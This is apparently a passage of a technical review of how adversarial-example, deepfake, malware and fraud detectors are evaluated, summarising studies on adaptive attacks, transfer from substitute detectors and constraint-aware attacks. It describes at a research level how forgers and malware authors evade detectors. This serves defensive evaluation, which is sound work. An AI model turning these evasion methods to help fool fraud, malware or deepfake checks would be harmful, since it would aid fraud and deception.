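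Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two were effective only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner advised developers to test on more than MNIST, to show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it, and to report at least the TPR at 1% FPR.

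### Detectors that had already passed adaptive tests

Developers took up part of this advice. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team chose thirteen recent defences, including several detectors, from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all had been published with an adaptive evaluation, but the team found stronger attacks on every one. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply to the team's first message.

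One of the detectors adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's scores for each label change. Its developers assumed that noise would disturb adversarial images more than natural ones, and reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks tend to produce images that either barely cross into the wrong class, so noise easily pushes them back, or receive the wrong label with abnormally high confidence. The detector caught both kinds of image, but an attacker does not need to produce either.

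They instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and detection fell to 17%. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, detected only 10% because it needed looser thresholds to keep its false-positive rate fixed. When they also accounted for the noise's effect during the search, detection fell to 0%. This is below the false-positive rate, so the detector was more likely to flag a natural image than an attack.

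Another, much better designed defence trains one detector for each class on adversarial images, and rejects an input if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. The developers' own adaptive test was weak because it tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Correcting this objective lowered robust accuracy at a 5% false-positive rate from 30% to 11%. Robust accuracy here is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered and for which the attack finds no altered version that the classifier accepts and mislabels.

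These attacks used well-known techniques, and several were simpler than those in the original papers. The choice of objective differed, and no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing could not be automated, so a detector that withstands a standard collection of attacks has not necessarily been tested against a strong one.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

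Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection has less of an advantage over classification than it seems to have, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong and doesn't have to find the correct label.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Suppose it makes errors on a share α of unaltered images, counting rejections as errors. Suppose also that, for a share β of images, it either gets the original wrong or can be fooled by a change of size up to ε. Then there is an ordinary classifier, which cannot reject inputs, that makes errors on at most a share α of unaltered images and fails on at most a share β when attackers can make changes of size up to ε/2.

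The proof builds the new classifier out of the old one. Given an image that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2:

1. Run the classifier that can reject. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the image for a version that it accepts, and use the label of that version.

If the old classifier is robust on the original image, the search always finds an image that the old classifier accepts, because the original is one and lies within ε/2 of the input. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the input, so it is within ε of the original. The old classifier correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier's answer is correct. By the same reasoning, a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

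A similar construction works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2 can be made robust to changes of size ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it, although it may then reject more unaltered images. The option to reject therefore lets a defence withstand changes about twice as large, which is useful but leaves the problem hard.

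The search in step 2 is impractical. For a neural network, it means solving an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, so the theorem does not produce a usable classifier. Someone could accept the proof and still argue that detection is computationally much easier than robust classification. Tramèr replies that researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust by spending more computation on each image. The available evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness, and the construction uses no more data than the original detector. This is a reason to doubt strong claims about detection, but it does not refute them.

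Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% for changes of size up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector had passed an adaptive test on MNIST that allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could turn one digit into another, so the test must have missed successful attacks.

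Tramèr could not apply this check to papers that reported only an AUC, because an AUC gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. The check requires either robust accuracy itself or a pair of error rates at a particular threshold.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee for each image, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 39% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255. A certified detector reached 37% at twice that limit. The theorem requires a true measure of distance, so it does not directly apply to attacks that cover part of an image with a patch.

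### Counting a detection only if every attack fails

Most detector papers report results separately for each attack algorithm. A detector that catches 90% of the images from each of three algorithms might miss the same 10% every time, or a different 10%. If the misses don't overlap, an attacker who tries all three gets through on 30% of images. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter count. The tester attacks each image in many ways, discards the attempts that do not fool the classifier, and counts the image as detected only if the detector flags every attempt that remains. This is the "TPR under attack" defined earlier, but measured over a fixed list of attacks instead of everything the attacker might do.

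Feature squeezing, one of five detectors tested, compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. On CIFAR-10, for one way of limiting the total change to the pixels, its AUC fell from 0.93 against attacks with the usual objective to 0.75 when every attack had to be caught. The share of natural images it flagged while catching 95% of attacks rose from 25% to 65%.

On CIFAR-10, the five detectors had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.72 and flagged 66% to 95% of natural images at a TPR of 95%, averaged over the different limits on changes. The detector with the lowest AUC combined the two most effective of the ten from the 2017 study, one that measured how typical an image is of its class and one that randomly altered the network. On MNIST, two of the five had AUCs above 0.9, but both still flagged about 30% of natural images.

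The stricter count can occasionally give a better score than a single hard attack. Feature squeezing had an AUC of only 0.735 against one of the objectives alone. Granese and colleagues explain that the results for a single attack leave out images that failed to fool the classifier, but the combined results include those images if any other attack succeeded. The two scores therefore cover different sets of images.

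A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that none of their attackers knows the detector. The method makes better use of existing attacks, and a detector that fails it is clearly weak, but one that passes has still not been tested against an attack designed to evade it.

### Checking whether an attack was strong enough

An adaptive attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the attack is weak. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attack on the detector that randomly altered the network, they would have reported that it still caught 60% of a fully informed attacker's images. Researchers have since developed ways to test the attacks.

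In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues test an attack by planting a weakness and checking whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they replace the defended network's last layer with one that has only two labels. They train this layer to give one label to the image and slightly altered versions of it, and the other label to at least one version at the edge of the permitted range, so a successful adversarial image certainly exists. An attack that often misses it is too weak to support any claim about the original network. They also try random changes to check that the planted example is not too easy to find.

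Detectors need two versions of this test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted image. If the detector rejects very little in the modified task, an attack could pass this version while ignoring the detector. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an image that the detector flags, so an attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which had weaknesses that stronger attacks could expose. Eleven evaluations scored below the 95% pass mark. One of these had reported a robust accuracy of 99% for a detector. Its attack ignored the detector and found the planted image 26% of the time in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% on the test and reduced the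 robust accuracy to below 12%. Two flawed evaluations passed, so a pass does not guarantee that an evaluation is sound. In one of them, the attack worked properly but the evaluation code gave it the wrong label to attack.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for signs of trouble while the attack runs. They identify six:

- The attack cannot calculate which direction to move in.
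- Tiny changes to the image make the model's output jump around.
- The attack finds a successful image but then returns a later, unsuccessful one.
- The search stops while it is still making progress.
- The attack fools a simplified stand-in but not the real model.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the changes, when success must be possible.

The third is an ordinary programming error, which they found in the four most widely used Python libraries for these attacks. The fifth is a sign that the attack does not account for part of the defence, such as a detector.

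Pintor and colleagues re-examined two detectors whose original attacks had stopped too early and become stuck. After they repaired the attacks, robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3% for one detector and from 77% to 1% for the other. An automatic attack from a popular collection reduced the second detector's robust accuracy to 3% with one objective, but only to 68% with another. A developer who ran only the second version would have reported a strong defence. Pintor and colleagues point out that the absence of warning signs does not prove robustness, since a better attack may always exist.

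The software used to run an attack can matter as much as the attack's objective. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. They scored each implementation by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, one well-known attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of objective.

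### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on detectors commonly include an attacker who knows the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers a detector from one neural network to another and, as its final evaluation, attacks the classifier and detector together. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical detector and tests it against an attacker who has full access to the classifier and detector and optimises a single objective that combines them. The value of such a test depends on how well the attack solves the combined problem, which Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomised network did not solve well.

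Other tests give the attacker slightly less access. *GeoDetect* (2026) describes a detector for models that process images and text. The detector compares each input with a batch of clean images. In one adaptive test, the attacker knows the model, the type of detector, how the developers calibrated it and the score it uses, but has to work with a different batch of clean images. This is realistic if the defender can keep the batch secret, but it is a weaker test than one that gives the attacker full access.

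Papers still commonly report AUC. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it for five families of attack, and for a detector trained on one family and tested on the other four. The detector did well on the unfamiliar families, which suggests that it had learned more than features specific to its training attacks. But those families were not designed to evade it, and the paper tests detector-aware attacks separately.

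Average results can also hide weak spots in classifiers trained to resist attacks. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) mislabelled 1% of a classifier's training images, choosing images they expected to be easy to push across a class boundary. An ordinary attack succeeded on 37% of normal images. For the mislabelled images that the classifier had learned, a change within the same limit restored the true label 91% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the danger, since getting the classifier to recognise a mislabelled truck as a truck should be easier than getting it to classify a truck as a frog.

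The theory has changed little since Tramèr's proof. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which proposes a new detector, accepts that detection can remain as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed. The most durable defence is still adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier itself on attacked images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this training scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. It finds no current defence that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle images and text.

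## Deepfake image detectors: what the attacker knows

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording generated or altered with AI so that it could pass for a real one. The fully informed attackers in the previous section had a copy of the detector they attacked. Forgers rarely have one, because a social network or dating site can keep its deepfake detector secret. Experiments on these detectors give some idea of how much protection this secrecy provides.

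### A detector that survived blurring and compression

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a neural network trained on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single image generator. The network also recognised images from ten other generators, and it had an AUC of 0.97 on a collection of 94,036 images. The AUC stayed above 0.94 after blurring and JPEG compression, which forgers may use to hide traces of editing.

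Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect:

| What the attacker changed | Access to the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest bit of each pixel, too little to see | White-box | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| 1% of the image's area, covered with the same noise pattern every time | White-box | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| The generator's settings for fine detail, in the same way every time | White-box | 0.99 | 0.17 |
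| The lowest bit of some pixels, chosen with a substitute detector | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

For the last attack, Carlini and Farid trained their own detector with a smaller network and a simpler procedure. Its AUC was 0.85, clearly worse than the target's. They altered fake images until this substitute classified them as real, then gave the same images to the target.

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector scores fakes lower than real images more often than not. At 0.22, a random altered fake scores higher than a random real image only 22% of the time, and at 0.0005 it does so in one pair out of 2,000. A defender who knew that every fake had been altered in this way could reverse the scores and get an AUC of 0.9995. But the reversed detector would pass ordinary fakes and flag real photographs, and a forger who found out could make a smaller change.

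Carlini and Farid also found that, with the detector set to a 5% false-positive rate, flipping the lowest bit of 2% of the pixels in each fake let 71% of the fakes get past it.

The detector's resistance to blurring and compression was a poor predictor of these results. Its developers had trained it on blurred and compressed images, so it had learned to handle them. More fundamentally, ordinary damage doesn't depend on the detector, so some changes raise the score, others lower it, and they largely cancel out. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n colour values, with weights of equal size w, and each value can change by ε. Random changes typically move the score by about √n × wε. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change moves it by n × wε, which is √n times as far. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the attacker's changes move the score about 390 times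 as far as random ones.

Experiments also show a large gap between random noise and attacks on real detectors, which are more complex than simple sums. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on seven detectors, using the same maximum size for both. On average, the noise lowered the AUC by 10–16%, depending on the size, and the attacks lowered it by 65–87%.

### Sixty detectors and two attacks

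An attack transfers when it is made on one detector and also works on another. The substitute in the 2020 experiment closely matched its target, because both networks belonged to the same family and had trained on fakes from the same generator. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much such similarities affect transfer.

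The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five sets of fakes. Four sets contained one kind of fake each, such as swapped faces or wholly synthetic ones, and the fifth contained all four kinds. The detectors trained on a single kind had a mean AUC of 0.93 on new fakes of that kind. Across all 60, the mean was 0.75 on a mixture of fakes and 0.63 when the mixture came from a different data set. Many of the detectors were therefore weak even before any attack.

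Mamede and colleagues then altered 2,000 fakes to evade each detector in turn, changing no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack algorithms, and a second attack designed to find changes that still work after the image is slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector that the fakes were altered to evade. Against the other 59 detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on average 7.2% of the time and the second attack 19.5%. These rates count only fakes that the detector being tested had caught before they were altered.

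Attacks transferred more often between similar detectors. The table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the transfer rate when the detectors' other features were held fixed.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| The same network design | 22 | 13 |
| The same kind of pretraining | 9 | 21 |
| The same set of training fakes | 3 | 19 |
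| Only the same broad family of designs | 4 | 7 |

Pretraining is probably the easiest of these for a forger to guess, because many developers start from the same few public networks.

The averages also don't show how much an attacker could gain from having several substitutes. Mamede and colleagues counted how often at least one altered version of a fake got past the target. The average success rate was 96%, or 64% when they excluded substitutes that had the target's network design or had trained on its complete set of fakes. These rates are upper limits, because the attacker would have to know which version to send. In the 64% case, each image had 60 or 80 versions. If each version had an independent 5% chance of success, 60 versions would be enough to get 95% of fakes through, so many of the versions must fail on the same images.

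### One image made against several detectors

A forger can also combine substitutes. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised a single altered image against six detectors at once and tested it on a seventh, using each of the seven as the test detector in turn. Attacks that used only one substitute worked well on detectors from the same family but poorly on others. Images made to fool detectors based on CLIP, a public network that relates pictures to text, left two detectors from another family with AUCs of 0.93 or more. The combined attack lowered the AUCs of those two to 0.13 and 0.26, and of all seven to between 0.02 and 0.36.

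These AUCs overstate what a forger could achieve, because Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the real images to make them look fake. They allowed changes of up to 16 levels, which they do not describe as invisible. The attack was less effective against five recent detectors that were not used to create it, whose AUCs fell from between 0.70 and 0.93 to between 0.15 and 0.67.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, found far higher transfer from single substitutes than the 60-detector study did. Their strongest attack succeeded 90% of the time when transferred between detectors of different designs. One likely reason is that all five detectors were trained on the same data. On images from a second data set, the rate was 67%, but part of that may be ordinary error, because the rate includes every attacked image that the detector gets wrong, and the detectors' mean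 AUC on that data set was only 0.80 without any attack.

### When part of the detector is public

Some detectors use a component of the image generator itself. Many generators work on a compressed version of the picture and have a part called an autoencoder, which compresses images and expands them again. Passing a picture through the autoencoder changes it slightly. Pictures that came from that generator usually change less than real photographs, because they came out of the same autoencoder in the first place. The detector therefore calculates

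reconstruction error = d(x, AE(x))

where x is the image, AE(x) is the image after compression and expansion, and d measures how different the two look. It flags images with a low error. This method needs no training and is easy to extend to a new generator.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three such detectors in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. A forger only has to make the fake harder to reconstruct, which requires access to the autoencoder but not the detector. They made the altered images without using any of the detectors and tested the same images on all three. Changing pixel values by 3 or 4 levels out of 255 was generally enough to bring the AUC to 0.5 or below. They altered only the fakes, so their figures measure only evasion, unlike Eddoubi and colleagues'. The experiment used only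 300 fakes and 100 real photographs.

Keeping the detector secret does little to protect it. If the detector includes the autoencoder from the forger's generator, and that generator is public, the forger has a copy of the autoencoder. If the detector doesn't include that autoencoder, it may miss the fake even without an attack. The attack also transferred between different autoencoders. It may be less effective when the forger uses a commercial image service and has no access to the service's autoencoder.

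One component resisted the attacks, an optional second score in the newest of the three detectors. This score is based on how well the generator's own image-making process restores the picture. It became more accurate as the alterations grew, because they moved the image away from what the generator normally produces. However, Demchenko and colleagues tested this on only 100 fakes, and neither of their attacks tried to evade the second score.

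### How much secrecy is worth

The results for the 60 detectors and the reconstruction-based ones are compatible, because secrecy protects a detector if forgers cannot obtain a substitute that reacts to changes in the same way. In the 60-detector study, most substitutes were a poor match, and on average at least four out of five attacks failed. With a reconstruction-based detector, the forger already has the part that determines how it reacts. A detector built on a public pretrained network lies somewhere between these cases.

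Secrecy also helps a detector most when the forger has a single try and learns nothing from the result. If a site lets people upload repeatedly and shows them which images it rejects, the 64% figure becomes more relevant than the 7% or 20%. Some forgers don't need an attack. Carlini and Farid point out that someone who wants a fake profile photo can use almost any face, so a detector that catches 90% of fakes would delay them by about ten uploads. Someone faking a particular event has fewer pictures to choose from.

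Defenders can benefit from examining an image later. A fact-checker who examines old photographs can use a detector that did not exist when the forger made them. This helps little on social media, where a post may reach most of its audience within hours.

### New fakes that nobody designed to evade detection

Detectors also fail on fakes that differ from their training data, even when nobody has tried to evade them. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible deepfakes during 2024. They tested three open-source image detectors on these images. The AUCs were 0.52 to 0.56, down from 0.94 to 0.99 on the data sets the detectors' developers had used.

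One of these detectors had its AUC fall from 0.94 to 0.56, but its F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.77 because it flagged nearly every image as fake. About 61% of the images in the collection are fake, so flagging every image would give an F1 of about 0.76.

The images in the collection are probably harder to classify than the average image online, since people often submitted pictures they could not judge themselves. A poor result also doesn't necessarily rule out a whole method. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) took the approach used by that detector, a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network, and raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%.

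The best scores are now much higher:

| Detector, tested on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images | AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-source detector in the original study | 0.56 | 99.9%, flagging nearly everything |
| Best open-source detector after retraining on part of the collection | 0.73 | Not compared here |
| Best commercial detector, December 2024 | 0.90 | 71%, with a precision of 99% |
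| BitMind, April 2026 version | 0.915 | 58% at a 1% false-positive rate |

The last row comes from *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), in which Miyachi and Uys tested the detector made by their own company, BitMind. BitMind's AUC is slightly higher than that of the 2024 commercial detector, but the difference is within the margin of error. The older detector may be better at the operating point. Its 99% precision and 71% detection rate imply that it flagged roughly 1% of the real images. At that false positive rate, BitMind's detector caught 58% of the fakes. On the collection's videos, BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.82 and caught 24% of the fakes at a 1% false positive rate.

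Miyachi and Uys also found generators for which the detector had a nearly perfect AUC but missed about half the fakes. On a collection of images from 36 generators, its overall AUC was 0.995. For four tools that fill in part of an existing picture, the AUCs were between 0.98 and 0.99, but the detector caught only 41–53% of the fakes at the fixed threshold. Most of a picture edited this way may be real, so it tends to score higher than a real photograph but still below the threshold. For another generator, Hourglass, the detector was worse at ranking fakes above real images, with an AUC of 0.86.

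In a table of results, these failures look like successful attacks, but they have different remedies. A lower threshold would catch more of the partly synthetic pictures, though it would also raise more false alarms, and those pictures would not change in response to the new threshold. Retraining also helps with new generators. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of their detector on images from recent generators that were not in the oldest version's training data. The AUC rose from 0.84 for the November 2025 version to 0.90 for the April 2026 version, which had been trained on other images from those generators.

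The same detector was much weaker against deliberately altered images. On the attacked images published by Eddoubi and colleagues, changes of up to 16 levels reduced its AUC from 0.97 to 0.82 and its detection rate at 1% false positives from 71% to 26%. Those attacks were optimised against other detectors, so an attacker targeting this one could probably do better.

### Training detectors on attacked images

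Adversarial training can make deepfake detectors more robust, though some tests exaggerate the benefit. Serrano and colleagues retrained their five detectors on images that they had altered with three attacks, using all five original detectors. On the data set used for training, the average success rate fell from 86% to 5% for attacks made with a detector of the same design, and from 69% to 6% for attacks made with a different design. But on the second data set, the rates were about 57%, slightly higher than before retraining. The mean AUC on unaltered images from that data set rose from 0.80 to 0.83, so readers could not tell from AUC that retraining had failed to protect the detectors there.

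Even the 5% figure comes from a static test, because Serrano and colleagues made the attacks against the original detectors and did not optimise new ones against the retrained versions.

In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested detectors against an attacker with full knowledge of each one. They used video rather than still images, with 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of political events. They set each detector's threshold to give 5% false positives, then let the attacker change pixel values by up to 1, 2 or 4 levels out of 255. The table compares an ordinary detector based on CLIP with two that use networks trained on attacked images.

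| Detector | AUC | Detection, no attack | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP detector | 0.781 | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP detector with adversarial training | 0.774 | 39.4% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 23.9% |
| Tau-Anchor, the team's own detector | 0.941 | 77.9% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 58.5% |

The first two detectors have almost the same AUC, but only one still works under attack. The contrast was sharper on a more general set of videos, where a detector designed to resist attacks had an AUC of 0.997 and caught every fake, but none after changes of 2 levels. Tau-Anchor had a slightly lower AUC of 0.988 and still caught 93%.

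Tau-Anchor starts from a network trained on attacked images. Cakiroglu and colleagues then trained it further on attacked clips, both real and fake, with an extra penalty for fakes that scored too close to the threshold. They included real clips because an attacker may want genuine footage to look fake, for example to discredit a recording of a politician. Changes of 1 level made four published detectors flag nearly every real clip. Changes of 2 levels raised Tau-Anchor's false-positive rate from 8% to 14% on the clips the researchers attacked.

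Cakiroglu and colleagues designed Tau-Anchor, the collection and the attacks, and outside researchers have broken many detectors that passed their developers' own adaptive tests. The team did try stronger attacks, which produced few further evasions. Tau-Anchor still has trouble with unfamiliar material. Its AUC before any attack was only 0.715 on a separate collection of official statements and generated political videos.

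## Malware and fraud detectors: attacks that must still work

A forger can change any pixel of a fake picture and still have a picture, but a program with a few bytes changed at random may no longer run. Fraudsters also cannot make a payment with a negative amount or edit the bank's own records about them. In the notation of the first section, these limits shrink A(x), the set of variants that still serve the attacker's purpose. A test that ignores these limits includes impossible attacks, and handling them badly can cause a test to overlook feasible ones.

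### Changing the numbers and changing the program

Many malware detectors convert a program into a list of numbers, called features, and score that list. For example, one feature might be 1 if an app requests access to the phone's location and 0 otherwise. A feature-space attack changes the numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes the program itself, and the detector then computes the features of the new version.

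Feature-space attacks are much easier to run, but there may be no working program that has the altered features. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes three obstacles to producing one. A list of features can't simply be converted back into a program, the new program has to keep its original function, and a valid change to a program often alters other features too. Problem-space attacks are still practical. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) presents an automated attack that took less than two minutes on average to turn a piece of malware into a variant that could evade a hardened detector.

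Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, measured what happens when developers harden a detector against the wrong kind of attack. They used two well-known Android detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. Drebin checks whether an app contains features such as particular permissions and function calls, while MaMaDroid models how the app's functions call one another. They retrained each detector on either altered feature lists or actual altered apps, then tested it on 100 altered malicious apps.

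| Detector and type of attack | Detection before retraining | Retrained on altered numbers | Retrained on altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, disguised permission requests | 42% | 53–55% | 88% |
| Neural-network version of Drebin, same attack | 61% | 50–62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid, reorganised code | 0% | 0% | 96% |

On unaltered apps, the AUC was about 0.99 for both versions of Drebin and above 0.90 for MaMaDroid, regardless of how the researchers had trained them. The AUC therefore did not distinguish the hardened version of MaMaDroid that caught 96% of the altered apps from the others, which caught none.

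The figures in the last column would probably be lower against a determined attacker. The attacks relied on knowing which features the detector used, but Berger and colleagues did not optimise them against the retrained detectors, and they trained and tested on the same type of attack. Retraining on one attack usually helped against others, but retraining the neural network on attacks that changed an app's code made it 5 to 7 percentage points worse at catching disguised permission requests.

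### Impossible transactions

The features of a financial record are close to being the record itself, so the main questions are whether an altered record could exist and whether the attacker controls the changed fields. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested how much these conditions matter, using four public data sets on fraud and loan defaults.

Their main measure is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve shows the detector's precision at each level of recall as the threshold moves:

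PR-AUC = ∫₀¹ precision d(recall)

A perfect detector has a PR-AUC of 1, while random guessing scores about the base rate rather than 0.5. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is therefore poor if 20% of the records are fraudulent but impressive if 0.1% are. Unlike AUC, PR-AUC reflects the low precision that comes with rare attacks, but it can't be compared between data sets with different base rates.

Zeng and colleagues ran the same attack under four sets of rules, which they call protocols:

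- Protocol A lets the attack change any feature, up to a size limit.
- Protocol B takes the records produced under Protocol A and discards the impossible ones.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack, so the search continues from a record that obeys the repaired rule.
- Protocol C2 also freezes fields that the attacker could not change, such as a credit bureau's records.

For the loan data, the repair recalculates the monthly instalment from the loan amount L, monthly interest rate r and number of months t:

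instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

The attacker can still request a different amount or term, but the instalment must match them. For the payment data, the repair ensures, for example, that a card has exactly one type rather than being part Visa and part Mastercard.

The table shows the PR-AUC of a neural network on three of the data sets. The number in brackets is the average number of possible records for which the attack changed the detector's decision.

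| Data set | No attack | A: no rules | B: filtered afterwards | C1: rules enforced | C2: rules and access enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |

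On the loan data, the attack without rules lowered the PR-AUC to 0.105, which is about as low as it can go when 20% of loans default. Nearly all the altered records were impossible. Filtering them out brought the PR-AUC back to 0.306, which made the detector look safe. But when the attack had to follow the rules from the start, it found more than 2,800 valid records that changed the detector's decision, so the recovery after filtering showed only that the original attack was bad at producing valid loans.

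Freezing some fields made the loan attack more successful. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without the freeze, but only 73% of those records were possible when it could change every field. The repair covers only the instalment, so the attack was probably breaking other rules, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

On the online payment data, an attacker who can alter only the fields they control lowers the detector's PR-AUC slightly, from 0.433 to 0.412, because the detector relies mostly on information held by the payment company. Testing under Protocols A and C1 leads to the opposite mistake of underestimating the detector, which looks nearly useless there.

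The choice of protocol can also change which model looks best. Under a black-box attack on the online payment data, the neural network was the most robust of three models without rules, and XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, was the least robust. Filtering the records afterwards reversed their positions.

Zeng and colleagues therefore ask for five numbers: PR-AUC without an attack, PR-AUC under attack, the share of altered records that are possible, the number of possible records that changed the decision, and the share of changed decisions that came from possible records. PR-AUC alone is not enough. In the loan results, it was 0.105 both when the attack had produced about four usable records and when it had produced 2,832.

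These results provide little evidence about whether an attack would be profitable, because the size limit applies to standardised features and a permitted change could cost the fraudster more than the fraud would earn. The main results are also averages of only three runs. Among the defences tested, adversarial training helped most on the three data sets with rules, raising the PR-AUC for loans under Protocol C2 from 0.105 to 0.316. Clipping unusually large or small values did not help.

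### Thirty Windows malware detectors

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) altered real Windows programs and compared 30 detectors that examine a file without running it. One, EmberGBDT, applies decision trees to expert-chosen features, such as the functions a program imports. Five are neural networks that learn from the file's raw bytes, and one of these, ResNet18, treats the file as a picture. The other 24 are variants of these networks designed to give mathematical guarantees against small changes.

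The team trained every detector on the same collection of programs, dating from 2017 or earlier, and gave each four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Performance** is F1 on a test set from the same collection, with the threshold set to give 1% false positives. The 24 variants decide by majority vote and kept their own operating points.
- **Stability over time** is F1 on programs dated from 2019 to 2022, averaged over ten periods and weighted by the number of programs in each.
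- **Robustness** is based on the share of altered malware that the detector still catches. The team plotted this share against the number of bytes an attacker may change or add, and took the area under the curve as a fraction of its maximum.
- **Speed** is e^(−t), where t is the average time in seconds needed to check one file without a graphics processor.

The robustness score is based on 5,000 programs, altered by overwriting or adding content in ways that leave their behaviour unchanged. The attacker could submit up to 500 queries and use the detector's scores to improve the next attempt. The altered files were also tested on detectors other than the one they were made to evade.

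| Detector | F1 | Stability over time | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| BBDnnRS | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

F1 was a poor guide to robustness. MalConv and EmberGBDT have the same F1 to two decimal places, but their robustness scores are 0.18 and 0.80. ResNet18 has the fifth-best F1, yet even the weakest attacks broke it. BBDnnRS has one of the worst F1 scores but ranks third for robustness. Across all 30 detectors, the rank correlation between F1 and robustness is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

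The exception is EmberGBDT, which came first on F1, stability and robustness. A developer who chose the detector with the highest F1 would therefore also have chosen the most stable and robust one. The result also shows that robustness need not reduce accuracy.

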